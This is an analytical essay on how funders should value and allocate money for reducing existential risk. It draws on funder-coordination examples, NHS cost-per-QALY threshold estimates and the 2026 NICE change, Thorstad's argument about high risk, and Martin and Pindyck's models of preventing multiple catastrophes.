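If each funder waits for the other to fund A, they fund B and C, and A, which both think is best, gets nothing. If both pay for A, half of their money is wasted. When neither knows what the other will do, in one equilibrium each pays for A with a probability of 40%. A then goes unfunded 36% of the time, and each funder expects a reduction of 11.2 basis points.

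The funders would do better to split the cost of A and spend what is left on their own second choices. If half the money for a project buys half the benefit, each would count this as 14 basis points. If B and C can't run at half size, they could toss a coin to decide who pays for A, which would also give each 14 basis points on average. Either agreement requires the funders to tell each other their plans and to have some trust that neither will understate its enthusiasm for A to avoid paying.

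GiveWell faced a similar problem in 2015, when it recommended that Good Ventures fund only part of what GiveWell's top charities could use. If Good Ventures had promised to fill every gap, other donors might have spent their money elsewhere, confident that the charities would lose nothing. A critic of the policy objected that Good Ventures was so much richer than the other donors that its fair share was probably more than 80%. Holding back can make sense as a way to bring in other money, but the charities have less money while the donors wait for one another.

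### What a small donor's dollar buys

Suppose a donor gives $1 million to a project that costs $20 million per basis point. If nobody else would have given the money, the gift removes a twentieth of a basis point. But if a large foundation with a bar of $100 million per basis point was going to fund the whole project, the foundation can now give $1 million less, so the donor has in effect added $1 million to its budget. The foundation can spend that money on its next-best grant, which removes only a hundredth of a basis point.

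Usually the donor isn't sure. If p is the chance that the foundation would have paid, a dollar given to the project removes

(1 − p) / (project's cost per basis point) + p / (foundation's bar)

With p = 80%, the $1 million removes 0.018 basis points in expectation, or about $56 million per basis point. A project that no large funder would fund, at $50 million per basis point, is then a slightly better buy, although it looks two and a half times as expensive.

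This favours projects that large funders can't or won't support, such as those involving political campaigning, and projects so new that large funders haven't noticed them. Coefficient Giving has estimated that the AI safety grants it suggests to other donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar it spends from Good Ventures in that field. Kaufman regrets not giving more to 80,000 Hours before Open Philanthropy began to fund it. Once a large funder supports an organisation, a small donor's gift to it may mostly save the large funder money.

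The formula also assumes that the foundation spends the money it saves on existential risk. If it would spend the money on malaria nets instead, the donor has in effect paid for nets. If it can't find enough good grants to make, the money may go unspent for years.

### Should everyone use the same bar?

If every funder used the same bar and the same estimates, moving money between them would do no more good by those estimates. But the estimates may be wrong, and funders who share them will all make the same mistakes. Coefficient Giving says it wants global health to depend less on any single funder, including itself. With more independent funders, a charity is safer if one of them changes course, and the risk of groupthink is lower. Transformer describes a similar concern in AI safety, where Coefficient Giving provides a very large share of the money. Donors, their advisers and the groups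 that monitor AI companies may all have much the same view of the danger.

Independent judgement also makes it more likely that a bad project gets funded. Suppose a grantmaker recognises a good project 80% of the time and mistakes a useless one for a good one 20% of the time. If two funders judge separately, and either can pay for a project alone, a good project gets funded 96% of the time instead of 80%, but a useless one gets funded 36% of the time instead of 20%. That may be a good trade if useless projects only waste money. It is a bad trade for projects that might increase the risk, because each additional funder raises the chance that at least one will pay for something harmful.

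However, two funders that will each pay up to $100 million per basis point can still judge applications separately and disagree about which projects meet that bar. If the richer one runs short of projects it believes in, it can give money to the other without asking to approve the grants. It then gives up some control, but its mistakes affect less of the field.

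## What does public health spending show, where both quantities have been estimated?

Funders of work on existential risk have to guess both what a basis point of risk reduction is worth and how much reduction their next dollar could buy. Economists have estimated the equivalent of both for health care in England. The government sets the National Health Service (NHS) budget, so paying for a new medicine leaves less for everything else.

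Benefits are usually measured in quality-adjusted life-years, or QALYs. One QALY is a year of life in perfect health. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *How should government choose between different life saving policy options* (2025) gives the example of a policy that adds a year at 50% quality to each of two people's lives, for a total of one QALY.

Health economists distinguish two thresholds. The demand-side threshold is the most that society would be willing to pay for a quality-adjusted life year (QALY). The supply-side threshold is the amount of extra cost that leads the health service to lose one QALY elsewhere, because it has to cut or forgo other care. For existential risk, the demand-side threshold corresponds to the value of a unit of good, and the supply-side threshold corresponds to the bar a funder should set when its budget is binding.

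### What a healthy year is worth

The Treasury values a QALY at £70,000 in 2020–21 prices, as the minister Livermore (2025) confirmed in a parliamentary answer, *Cost Benefit Analysis*. The figure is closely related to the value of a statistical life. According to the UK government's *Annexe 1* (2020), it comes from an estimate of about £60,000 for a year of life, based on 1999 data about what people would pay for safety.

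*The social value of a QALY* reports a project that derived the value of one healthy year from the value transport officials put on preventing a death. The results ranged from £10,000 to £70,000, depending on the model. Most ways of analysing a survey in the same project gave £18,000 to £40,000. The Treasury's figure is at the top of those ranges, though inflation since the project accounts for some of the difference.

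### What the NHS gives up

Claxton, Martin and colleagues (2015), in *Methods for the estimation of the National Institute for Health and Care*, made the first estimate of the supply side from data. They had no record of what the NHS dropped each time it bought a new medicine. But England then had 152 primary care trusts, local bodies that paid for care in their areas, and some had more money than others.

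*Health Opportunity Costs*, a later study that asked experts about the uncertainty in the estimate, summarises the method. The original researchers first worked out how a change in a trust's budget changed its spending in each of 23 disease areas, and then how spending in each area changed the number of deaths from those diseases. To use invented figures, if a 1% larger budget means 0.6% more spending on cancer, and 1% more spending on cancer means 0.4% fewer cancer deaths, then a 1% larger budget prevents 0.24% of cancer deaths. Finally, they converted deaths into years of life, and years of life into QALYs, allowing for care that improves life without extending it.

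Areas with sicker people tend to receive more money and also have more deaths, so a simple comparison of rich and poor trusts would have been misleading. The researchers adjusted for each area's needs and used instrumental variables, a statistical technique that relies on differences in spending that have no other connection with deaths.

Claxton and colleagues' central estimate was £12,936 per QALY, based on spending in 2008 and deaths from 2008 to 2010. At that rate, a medicine that adds £10 million to the NHS's costs displaces other care that would have produced about 773 QALYs. They estimated an 89% probability that the true figure was below £20,000 and a 97% probability that it was below £30,000. Those probabilities assume that the model's structure is correct, but Claxton and colleagues thought that doubts about the structure made the central estimate more likely to be too high than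 too low.

They also found that changes in spending affected health more in trusts under greater financial pressure, as we would expect if returns diminish. This is a direct, though rough, observation of the slope of a returns curve.

### How far to trust the estimate

The researchers found an effect of spending on deaths in only 11 of the 23 disease areas. In the others, such as mental health, care mostly improves quality of life, so they had to infer the effect of spending in other ways.

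The conversion from deaths to years of life is another weak point. *The cost-per-QALY threshold in England* examines two assumptions that push the result in opposite directions, and nobody knows whether the errors cancel out. The first, that a year's spending affects health only in that year, probably understates the benefit, since a patient treated for heart disease this year may also be less likely to die next year. The second, that a person whose death the NHS prevents returns to the general population's risk of dying, is optimistic, because someone who survives a heart attack usually still has a bad heart.

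*Critique of CHE Research Paper 81* (2013), from the Office of Health Economics, points out that trusts may have differed in how they did their accounts. An apparent difference in cancer spending could then be a difference in bookkeeping. (The Office receives money from the pharmaceutical industry's trade body, which would like a higher threshold, but the objection is a reasonable one.)

In a study of Welsh health boards, *Opportunity costs and local health service spending decisions*, the researchers couldn't link particular cuts to particular new medicines, and they doubted that budgets were fixed, fully spent and free of waste. If managers pay for a medicine by eliminating waste, no patient loses a treatment, but the medicine still isn't free, because the managers could have spent the savings on other care.

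Later estimates have mostly been lower. *Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal really cause 229,000 excess deaths?* (2026) puts the published estimates from Claxton's group, which cover spending between 2003 and 2017, at about £6,000 to £13,000 per QALY. The Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) uses £15,000 in its impact assessments. Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues (2026), in *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative*, consider the agreement between the estimates remarkable. The agreement would be stronger evidence if fewer of the estimates came from the same group.

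Some economists reject this use of the estimates altogether. Sampson and Cookson, quoted in Healthcare Economist's *Does the UK use 15000 30000 or a 70000 per QALY* (2024), argue that the marginal cost of a QALY is at best a weak guide to the health service's past performance, and not enough to guide decisions about the future. They have a point, since the next cut need not resemble the average past one. But anyone who approves a medicine has to assume something about the value of the care it displaces, whether or not they use the estimates.

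### The range that NICE uses

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which new medicines offer good enough value for the NHS. The NHS in England must then fund those medicines, normally within three months. From 2004 until 2026, NICE's standard threshold was £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY.

According to DHSC's *NICE cost effectiveness threshold regulations* (2025), NICE's threshold range reflected patterns in what its committees had already approved. It was not based on estimates of what people would pay for better health or of what it costs to produce. Zhang arrived at $100 million per basis point similarly, by working back from a project that people had come to think worth funding. A threshold set this way keeps decisions consistent with one another, but if the early decisions were too generous, the later ones will be too.

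| Amount per QALY | What it measures | Prices or years |
|---|---|---|
| £70,000 | Treasury's value of a QALY | 2020–21 prices |
| £12,936 | NHS cost of a QALY, original estimate | 2008 spending, 2008–10 deaths |
| £6,000–13,000 | NHS cost of a QALY, range of published estimates | Spending between 2003 and 2017 |
| £15,000 | DHSC's figure for displaced care | In use in 2025 |
| £20,000–30,000 | NICE's old standard range | Cash, unchanged from 2004 |
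| £25,000–35,000 | NICE's new standard range | Cash, from April 2026 |

If a quality-adjusted life year is worth £70,000 and costs the NHS £15,000 to produce at the margin, another pound of NHS spending produces about £4.70 of benefit. This ratio of value to marginal cost is the shadow price of the NHS budget. It is approximate because the two figures use different price years, but some evidence supports both.

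The two figures are useful for different decisions. In November 2024, DHSC used the Treasury's figure to value the health benefits of a higher legal age for buying tobacco at £417 million, or roughly 6,000 QALYs. That was the right figure because the cost of such a law falls mostly outside the NHS budget. For a programme of its own that prevented the same amount of smoking, the NHS should pay no more than about £89 million, because it could gain as many QALYs elsewhere for that money, at £15,000 each.

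### A looser range in 2026

On 1 December 2025, the government announced that NICE's range would rise to £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY, as part of a trade deal with the United States. NICE (2025), in *Changes to NICE's cost-effectiveness thresholds confirmed*, expected the change to add three to five approvals a year to the existing 70 or so. It already recommended 91% of the medicines it evaluated. The new range took effect in April 2026, but it doesn't apply to medicines for ultra-rare diseases, for which NICE can pay £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY.

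The government's reasons concerned trade and investment and had little to do with what the NHS gives up. It wanted to make the UK more attractive to drug companies, and the deal exempted British drug exports worth at least £5 billion a year from American tariffs for three years or more. DHSC also argued that an elected government should set the threshold because, unlike NICE, it can weigh health against trade and investment.

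The drug industry also argued that inflation had eroded the threshold. In *Why the government must urgently raise the NICE cost-effectiveness threshold*, the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry calculated that £30,000 in 2025 was worth only £15,847 in the money of 1999, when the government founded NICE. NICE didn't formally adopt the range until 2004, so starting in 1999 exaggerates the loss. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues reply that a supply-side threshold isn't a price index. Inflation may well raise the cost of a QALY, but if the range was about twice that cost to begin with, raising it in line with prices keeps it too high.

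Their main objection is that the change will lose more health than it gains. If the NHS gives up a QALY for every £15,000 it diverts, a medicine at the old limit of £30,000 per QALY displaces two QALYs for each one gained. The figure is 2.3 at the new limit of £35,000, and about 1.7 even at £25,000. The old range may already have done harm. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues cite an estimate that new drugs approved between 2000 and 2020 caused a net loss of 1.25 million QALYs.

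The main effect may be higher prices rather than extra approvals. If a company would have sold a medicine at £30,000 per QALY and now charges £35,000, the additional £5,000 buys no health and displaces a third of a QALY. Foundations that publish a bar take a similar risk. Most of their grantees don't make a profit, but an applicant who knows that a funder will pay $100 million per basis point has less reason to find a way to do the work for $50 million.

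### Deaths from the deal

Cross, Claxton and Hill estimated the total harm in *Health costs of the UK-US trade deal on pharmaceuticals* (2026). The deal commits the government to raising spending on new medicines from 0.3% of GDP to at least 0.6% by 2036, and reduces the rebates companies pay to the NHS. They calculated that, unless the NHS received more money, these changes would divert £44.7 billion from other NHS care in England by the end of 2036 and cause about 229,000 excess deaths. By comparison, there were 137,000 excess deaths in the pandemic between March 2020 and June 2022.

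The figure covers the whole deal, so it overstates what the higher threshold alone would do. *Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal really cause 229,000 excess deaths?* adds that Cross and colleagues counted no health benefit from the extra medicines, and that medicine prices often fall by more than 90% when patents expire. The same critique applies their method to a recent pay settlement for doctors and gets 110,000 to 130,000 deaths. A pay rise without extra funding does leave less money for other care, so this result does not show that the method is absurd, although it is meant to. Leaving out the medicines' benefits is the more serious flaw.

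It probably doesn't reverse the conclusion, though. If every extra pound bought health at £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY and displaced care at £15,000 per QALY, the medicines would make up for 43% to 60% of the lost health. They would make up for all of it only if the displaced care cost as much per QALY as the medicines, which Claxton and colleagues considered very unlikely. The gap would narrow if medicines became cheaper after their patents expired, and widen if the NHS paid more for medicines it would have bought anyway.

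### The government's reply

The government denies that other care will suffer. Wes Streeting, then health secretary, told MPs in December 2025 that the NHS would not cut its budgets to pay for the deal, according to Healthcare Management's *'We will not cut NHS budgets to fund this,' Streeting assures*. He said he would talk to the Treasury if the NHS couldn't absorb the cost. In a letter to MPs in July 2026, DHSC said it did not recognise the analysis of excess deaths. DHSC objected that the analysis assumed cuts to frontline services would pay for the medicines, when the government had already secured record funding. It also expected spending on new medicines to rise even without the deal. Beyond the Vote (2026), which summarises the letter, reports that DHSC put the cost at about £1 billion over the current spending period and counted nine additional approvals.

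If the Treasury provided new money for medicines alone, the cost would fall on taxpayers instead of on other patients, so paying £35,000 for a QALY that society values at £70,000 would be worthwhile. NICE's new range is therefore too high for a fixed budget and too low for one that grows to cover every worthwhile purchase.

But DHSC told The Pharmaceutical Journal that the money would come from the increase it received at the 2025 spending review, about six months before the deal. In the journal's *NICE medicines thresholds*, the health economist Ed Wilson points out that money the NHS hasn't yet allocated also has other uses. If the NHS can produce a QALY for £15,000 by shortening waiting lists, spending an increase on medicines at £35,000 per QALY deprives patients of as much health as a cut would, because they never receive care the money could have provided.

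The government can still argue that trade and investment are worth the loss. On the figures above, each £1 billion diverted from other care loses about 67,000 QALYs, which the Treasury would value at £4.7 billion. The medicines and the wider economic benefits together have to be worth more than that. DHSC has an impact assessment that might show whether they are. It hadn't published the assessment when Jonathan Benger, NICE's chief executive, gave evidence to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Innovation in the NHS* (2026) inquiry in June, and Benger hadn't seen it.

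### Cost-effective but unaffordable

Some treatments pass a cost-effectiveness test but would still cost more than a health service can afford. Bilinski, Neumann and colleagues (2017) argue in *When cost-effective interventions are unaffordable* that this is true of many global health programmes, and that cost-effectiveness studies should also report the effect on the budget.

The economist James Lomas and colleagues, including Claxton, regard "cost-effective but unaffordable" as a paradox. If a treatment does more good than the care the service would give up to pay for it, the service should give up that care. If that seems intolerable, the threshold must understate the loss. They propose a lower threshold for purchases that take a large share of the budget, because the service would have to cut increasingly valuable care to pay for them. The 2015 estimate is consistent with this, since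 spending changes had a larger effect where money was tighter.

Suppose a new treatment for a common disease costs £5 billion a year and produces 357,000 QALYs, at £14,000 each. The first £1 billion of care it displaces would have produced QALYs at £15,000 each, the next at £14,000, and so on down to £11,000 for the fifth. The NHS would lose 389,000 QALYs to gain 357,000, even though the treatment passes a threshold of £15,000 per QALY. The threshold for a purchase of this size should be about £12,800. The same reasoning led a funder with $4 billion to refuse a $3 billion project, even though its cost per unit of benefit was below the funder's maximum.

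Charlton's *The ethics of aggregation in cost-effectiveness analysis* opposes such a rule on the grounds that a treatment for a common disease is really many treatments for individual patients. The paper compares a health service to a shelf and treatments to books of different widths. A new book pushes others off, and a wide one seems to push off better books. Most of this apparent link between budget impact and opportunity cost disappears if one considers the patients separately, because treating one patient with a common disease displaces no more care than treating one with a rare disease at the same price. It then seems unfair to refuse the first patient because many others have the same disease. Charlton also doubts that real health services displace care in the orderly way the theory assumes.

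The fairness objection is serious for a health service, but it doesn't reduce the number of QALYs lost. It matters little for a foundation that reduces existential risk. Two projects aren't owed equal treatment just because they cost the same per basis point, and everyone alive benefits from whichever one the foundation chooses.

### What a foundation cannot observe

The NHS estimates are possible because people die every year in every part of England, officials record the causes, and local budgets differ. Even with 152 trusts to compare, economists' estimates of the cost of a QALY differ by a factor of two or more, and the government chose a range above nearly all of them.

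No such data exist for existential risk. A funder can keep a list of the best applications it turned down, so that it knows which projects its last grant displaced, but it has only its own staff's guesses of how much those projects would have reduced the risk.

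## Does a basis point become worth more as total risk falls?

A buyer with enough money should keep reducing risk until the next basis point costs as much as it is worth. This rule is easy to apply if every basis point is worth the same. A foundation that removes ten of the 1,667 basis points of risk that Ord estimates can safely assume so, but governments that together remove hundreds may change the value of the next one.

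A fall in this century's total risk doesn't by itself change the value of reducing that risk by a basis point. The expected value of the future is the chance of surviving this century multiplied by the value of survival, so cutting the risk from 20% to 19.99% adds exactly as much as cutting it from 1% to 0.99%. A basis point becomes worth more only if survival becomes worth more, for instance because later centuries have become safer. Its dollar value can also fall, because heavy spending makes people poorer, so each further dollar is harder for them to give up.

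### Several dangers at once

Reducing one danger by a basis point lowers total risk by less than a basis point while other, independent dangers remain. If danger B has a 50% probability this century, reducing danger A by a basis point raises the chance of surviving both by only half a basis point (0.0001 × 0.5). Once somebody eliminates B, the same work on A adds a full basis point and does twice as much good.

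This doubling applies to basis points of one danger. A basis point of total risk already accounts for the other dangers, so when they shrink, its value stays the same and its cost falls. If a project reduces danger a at $100 million per basis point, it reduces total risk at $200 million per basis point while b is 50%, and at $100 million once b is gone. A funder that both lowers its cost estimate and raises its value estimate is counting the same gain twice.

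Safeguards against the same danger, by contrast, make each other less useful. In the earlier example of a pathogen that must first spread and then destroy civilisation, halving one of the two chances made it half as useful to halve the other. Success against pandemics therefore makes further work on pandemics less useful and work on nuclear war more useful.

People tend to miss the second effect. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, asked participants to divide a fixed budget among several independent existential risks. Participants spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. The pattern persisted when the researchers emphasised the chances of survival, according to the abstract. Elga gives an example in which humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40%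 chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80%, because the chance of surviving both becomes 3.6% (9% × 40%) rather than 3.2% (4% × 80%). The researchers suggest showing decision-makers complete ways of dividing the budget, each labelled with its estimated reduction in total risk.

These examples depend on enormous risks. A commenter pointed out that one case in the study started with humanity having less than a 0.1% chance of survival, and that adding up the reductions works well when each risk is below 10%. Elga largely agreed. If humanity has a 90% chance of surviving one danger and a 99% chance of surviving the other, a small cut in the larger risk does only 10% more good than an equal cut in the smaller one.

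A single danger that lasts for years can produce a similar effect. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* models safety knowledge as scaling down the hazard at every later moment. The chance of surviving is e^(−H), where H is the hazard added up over the whole dangerous period. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 75%, halving H lowers it to 50%, which removes 2,500 basis points, and halving H again removes about 2,070. If the risk starts at 94%, the first halving removes only about 1,875 basis points and the second removes 2,500. A halving removes the most when the risk starts at 75%, so only people who put the risk above 75% should expect early successes to make later ones larger.

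### Risk in later centuries

The simplest model of the long-run future gives every century the same value and the same risk r. Removing a small amount of risk δ this century adds δ to the chance of reaching the end of it. Someone who gets that far can expect, counting this century,

1 + (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + … = 1/r

centuries of civilisation, so the cut is worth δ/r centuries. At a risk of 20% per century, a basis point is worth 0.0005 centuries, or about 18 days. At 1%, it is worth 0.01 centuries, or a year.

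In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad (2023) uses this result against people who believe both that existential risk is very high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable. The first belief undermines the second, although it would seem to support it. If the risk is 20% in every century, humanity can expect only four more centuries, compared with almost a thousand if the risk is 0.1%. At the higher risk, if humanity were saved from one danger, it would probably die of another soon after.

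Thorstad also considers relative reductions. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is worth f centuries, whatever the starting risk, so halving a 20% risk is worth the same as halving a 2% risk. Eliminating the risk completely is worth only one extra century. An extra century is an enormous benefit, but a project that removes a trillionth of the risk is worth only a trillionth of a century. *High risk, low reward* suggests that lifting several people out of poverty may do more good than such a project.

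Letting later centuries become more valuable raises all the figures, but it makes pessimism even more costly. Thorstad tries a version in which the tenth century is worth ten times as much as the first, and another in which it is worth a hundred times as much. The table converts the formulas into the value of one basis point, measured in centuries like the present one:

| Value of later centuries | Risk 20% per century | Risk 1% | Risk 0.1% |
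|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Grows in proportion to time | 0.0025 | 1 | 100 |
| Grows with the square of time | 0.0225 | 199 | 199,900 |

*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) reaches a related conclusion through discounting: acknowledging a high risk of extinction can weaken people's incentive to prevent it.

In *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction*, Ord (2014) found that his simple model makes the value of risk reduction "large, but not overwhelming", and used the model to work out which further assumptions would make the value vast. Sittler (2018), in *The expected value of the long-term future*, reports Ord's explanation that when risk is low, removing a percentage point protects a longer future, but few percentage points remain and each is harder to remove. If removing a basis point is worth twenty times as much when total risk is 1% as when it is 20%,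 and also costs twenty times as much, a dollar does the same good in both cases.

Ord has also argued in an interview that the work is worth doing whether risk is high or low. According to *The value of x-risk reduction*, this is because low risk makes the future more valuable, while high risk suggests that the world has neglected the problem and that the next dollar can achieve a lot. The first reason concerns the value of a basis point, and the second concerns its cost. High risk favours more spending only if a basis point's lower cost makes up for its lower value, which Ord's argument doesn't establish.

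The r that determines the value in δ/r is the risk in later centuries. Thorstad uses one r for every century, but Sittler separates this century's risk from later risk and finds that this century's risk doesn't affect the value. If governments cut this century's risk from 20% to 10% and every later century remains at 20%, the next basis point is still worth 18 days.

Spending raises the value of further reductions only if its effects last. If people can reduce the risk by a fraction f in every century at once, the benefit is

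f / (1 − f) × 1/r

centuries. At a starting risk of 20%, a 10% reduction that lasts forever is worth just over half a century, a 50% reduction five centuries and a 90% reduction 45. Here each success does make the next more valuable. Ord gives arms control and stable institutions for managing risk as examples of work whose benefits might carry over to later dangers. *High risk, low reward* accepts that an institution might last several centuries, but doubts that anything founded today will still be lowering risk millions of years from now.

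### If the danger passes

The usual reply to Thorstad is that risk is high now but will fall. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis and shows that it can restore a very high value, provided that the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. The table uses Thorstad's formula to give the value of removing one basis point now if the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period:

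| Dangerous period | Later risk 1% | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 10 months | 8 years | 80 years |
| 10 centuries | 9 weeks | 17 months | 13 years |
| 50 centuries | 18 days | 18 days | 19 days |

The bottom row is almost the same as it would be if the danger never passed. *High risk, low reward* compares this to someone with a 20% chance of dying each day. Spending heavily on survival makes sense if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, the person has little hope of reaching the end and would do better to spend the money on enjoying the time that remains.

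Sittler gives several reasons why the risk might fall. If a few causes, such as wars between great powers, produce most of the risk, then surviving for a long time would be evidence that humanity had dealt with them. Humanity might also finish inventing every dangerous technology, or settle other stars, so that no local disaster could kill everyone. But surviving all the dangerous inventions could be hard. If there were 500 of them, each carrying an independent 1% risk, the chance of surviving them all would be less than 1%.

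Thorstad doubts the arguments that risk will fall as people become wiser or richer. A unified world government would care about everyone's safety rather than one country's, but some countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population, so safety could be at most twenty times as important to a world government as it is to those countries' governments. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, richer societies spend more on safety until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, when most pessimists worry about technology, and that it assumes societies spend the right amount on safety. Safety technologies can also be dangerous, since a system that deflects asteroids away from Earth could deflect one towards it.

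These objections don't address the reason that matters most to many people who worry about AI, which is that advanced AI might end the dangerous period, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the other risks. Thorstad mentions this argument in a footnote but doesn't assess it. One participant in the discussion of *The discount rate is not zero* put the long-run risk at around one in a million per century, roughly the rate at which humanity might meet alien civilisations. If risk fell to that level after two centuries at 20% per century, a basis point of reduction today would be worth about 80 centuries.

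Humanity may also face more than one dangerous period. Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?* proposes that there will be a series of "great filters", each with unusually high risk. Three more filters, each with a 20% risk, would roughly halve the value of getting through the present one. That value would still be large if the risk is very low after the last filter.

I don't need to be—and nobody needs to be—confident that the danger will pass for this to matter.

 

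Suppose there is a 90% chance that the risk stays at 20% forever and a 10% chance that it falls to 0.1% after this century. A basis point is then worth 0.9 × 0.0005 + 0.1 × 0.1, or about 0.01 centuries. This is one year, about twenty times what a basis point would be worth if the risk were certain to stay at 20%. Thorstad's argument is therefore strongest against the few pessimists who are nearly sure that high risk is permanent.

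Uncertainty about a constant risk has a similar effect. A commenter on *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?* suggests treating every possible level of risk per century as equally likely at first, then revising the estimate as humanity survives. The estimated risk falls from 50% for the first century to 10% after eight centuries of survival, even though the true risk never changes.

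### When safety takes a large share of income

The value of a dollar also changes when the sums are large. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) ask what share of consumption society would give up, now and forever, to prevent various catastrophes. Most of the catastrophes they consider make people poorer without killing everyone, so the results need some adjustment before they apply to extinction.

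In their simplest example, two catastrophes will each halve consumption at a later date unless society prevents them. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption, both today and later. Welfare is the sum of −1/consumption at the two dates, so an extra dollar matters four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved.

| Catastrophes prevented | Consumption today | Consumption later | Welfare |
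|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

Preventing either catastrophe alone is worth 40% of consumption and costs 35%, so each passes a cost-benefit test. Preventing both is worth only 60%, not 80%. After paying for the first, society would give up at most a third of what it has left to prevent the second, which costs 35%. It should therefore prevent one and accept the other.

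The amounts a planner would give up to avoid separate risks can't simply be added together, because the total can't exceed all consumption. *The Economics of p(doom)* finds that a planner would sacrifice almost all consumption to avoid an extinction risk that keeps growing, so a planner who faced two such risks couldn't give up that much for each.

Choosing the catastrophes with the best ratio of benefit to cost can also go wrong. In their full model, Martin and Pindyck convert each catastrophe's benefit and cost into units of welfare, B and K. Benefits add and costs multiply, so society should choose the group with the highest value of

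(1 + sum of the Bs) / product of the (1 + K)s

In one example, preventing the first catastrophe has a benefit of 8 and a cost of 0.4, and preventing the second has a benefit of 36 and a cost of 4. The first has the better benefit-cost ratio, 20 against 9. But preventing only the second scores highest, at 7.4, against 6.4 for preventing either the first alone or both. With the same welfare function as before, the costs are 29% and 80% of consumption, so paying for both would leave people with 14% of their consumption. If society can prevent part of a catastrophe, ranking by benefit-cost ratio works again, and society should eliminate the first and about 37% of the second.

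Society can also miss the best combination if it chooses one catastrophe at a time to prevent. In another example, preventing the largest catastrophe is the best single choice and costs a third of consumption, while preventing each of two smaller ones costs a fifth. Preventing the largest and one of the smaller ones gives a score of 1.39, and adding the third lowers the score. Preventing only the two smaller ones gives a score of 1.41.

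Martin and Pindyck apply the model to seven real dangers, including pandemics, nuclear terrorism and floods, using estimates that they call speculative. The amounts society would pay to prevent each danger on its own add up to 46% of consumption, but preventing all seven together is worth only 34%. Preventing any one of them alone is worth more than it costs, yet society should leave out earthquakes and climate catastrophe. If people are more averse to risk, society should prevent climate catastrophe but leave out bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes.

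An extinction risk makes it less valuable to reduce other extinction risks, since it may leave nobody to benefit. A catastrophe that makes people poorer has the opposite effect, because any further loss then hurts more. In the two-catastrophe example, preventing the first would be worth only 33% of consumption if the second didn't exist. The two kinds of danger can also interact. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2019) counts deaths as well as lost income, and finds that the risk of pandemics makes people willing to pay considerably more to avoid economic disasters.

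Whatever the danger, giving up another dollar reduces welfare more when society already spends more on safety. With the same welfare function, the loss is 2% larger when safety already takes 1% of income than when it takes nothing, 23% larger at 10%, and four times as large at 50%. The most that society should pay for a basis point falls accordingly. Jones's model already allows for this.

### More than one place to stop

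The price of a basis point usually rises with spending, because buyers use up the cheap projects. If the value of a basis point stays the same or falls, price equals value at only one level of spending, which is where buyers should stop. If the value rises too, the price can exceed it at one level of spending and be below it again at a higher level.

A basis point of risk reduction can become worth more as total risk falls if the reductions last. If the risk is 20% per century, halving it in every century adds five centuries to humanity's expected future. The next halving adds ten, and the one after that adds twenty. If each halving costs only 50% more than the last, the first might not be worth its price even though all three together are.

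Separate dangers can have the same effect. Suppose two independent dangers each carry a 50% risk, eliminating either costs $30 trillion, and a basis point of total risk is worth $10 billion (a low figure that keeps the sums small). Eliminating one danger removes 2,500 basis points, worth $25 trillion, so governments that consider them one at a time will do nothing. Eliminating both costs $60 trillion and removes 7,500 basis points, worth $75 trillion. Governments have to evaluate the two projects together to see that eliminating both dangers is the better choice.

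The speed of spending also matters. If world income is $100 trillion a year, spreading the $60 trillion over a decade takes 6% of income each year. With the same welfare function, that reduces welfare as much as losing about $64 trillion a dollar at a time, so the programme is still worthwhile. Spending it all in one year would take 60% of that year's income and reduce welfare as much as losing $150 trillion a dollar at a time, which is twice what the programme is worth.

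A philanthropist can usually ignore all this. At $100 million per basis point, removing 100 basis points costs $10 billion, or 0.01% of a year's world income, and makes work on the remaining dangers only about 1% more valuable. The main exceptions are gifts that might lower risk for centuries and gifts whose value depends on what governments do. For example, if there is an even chance that governments will eliminate a separate 50% danger, a donor should value work on the other dangers 50% more than if that danger were certain to remain.

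A single government can often ignore it too. Shulman and Thornley's package would cost the United States about $40 billion a year, or little more than 0.1% of GDP, so an ordinary cost-benefit test is adequate. But at the 15.8% of GDP in Jones's baseline, the last dollar spent would reduce welfare by about 40% more than the first.

Governments acting together are more likely to reach such sums, and they can do so through many small programmes. Martin and Pindyck consider many identical dangers. Society would pay 2% of consumption to prevent each one, and doing so costs 1.5%. With the welfare function used above, society should prevent 17 of them, but only six if it is much more averse to risk. If there were fifty, officials who assessed each one separately would approve preventing them all and spend more than half of the world's consumption.
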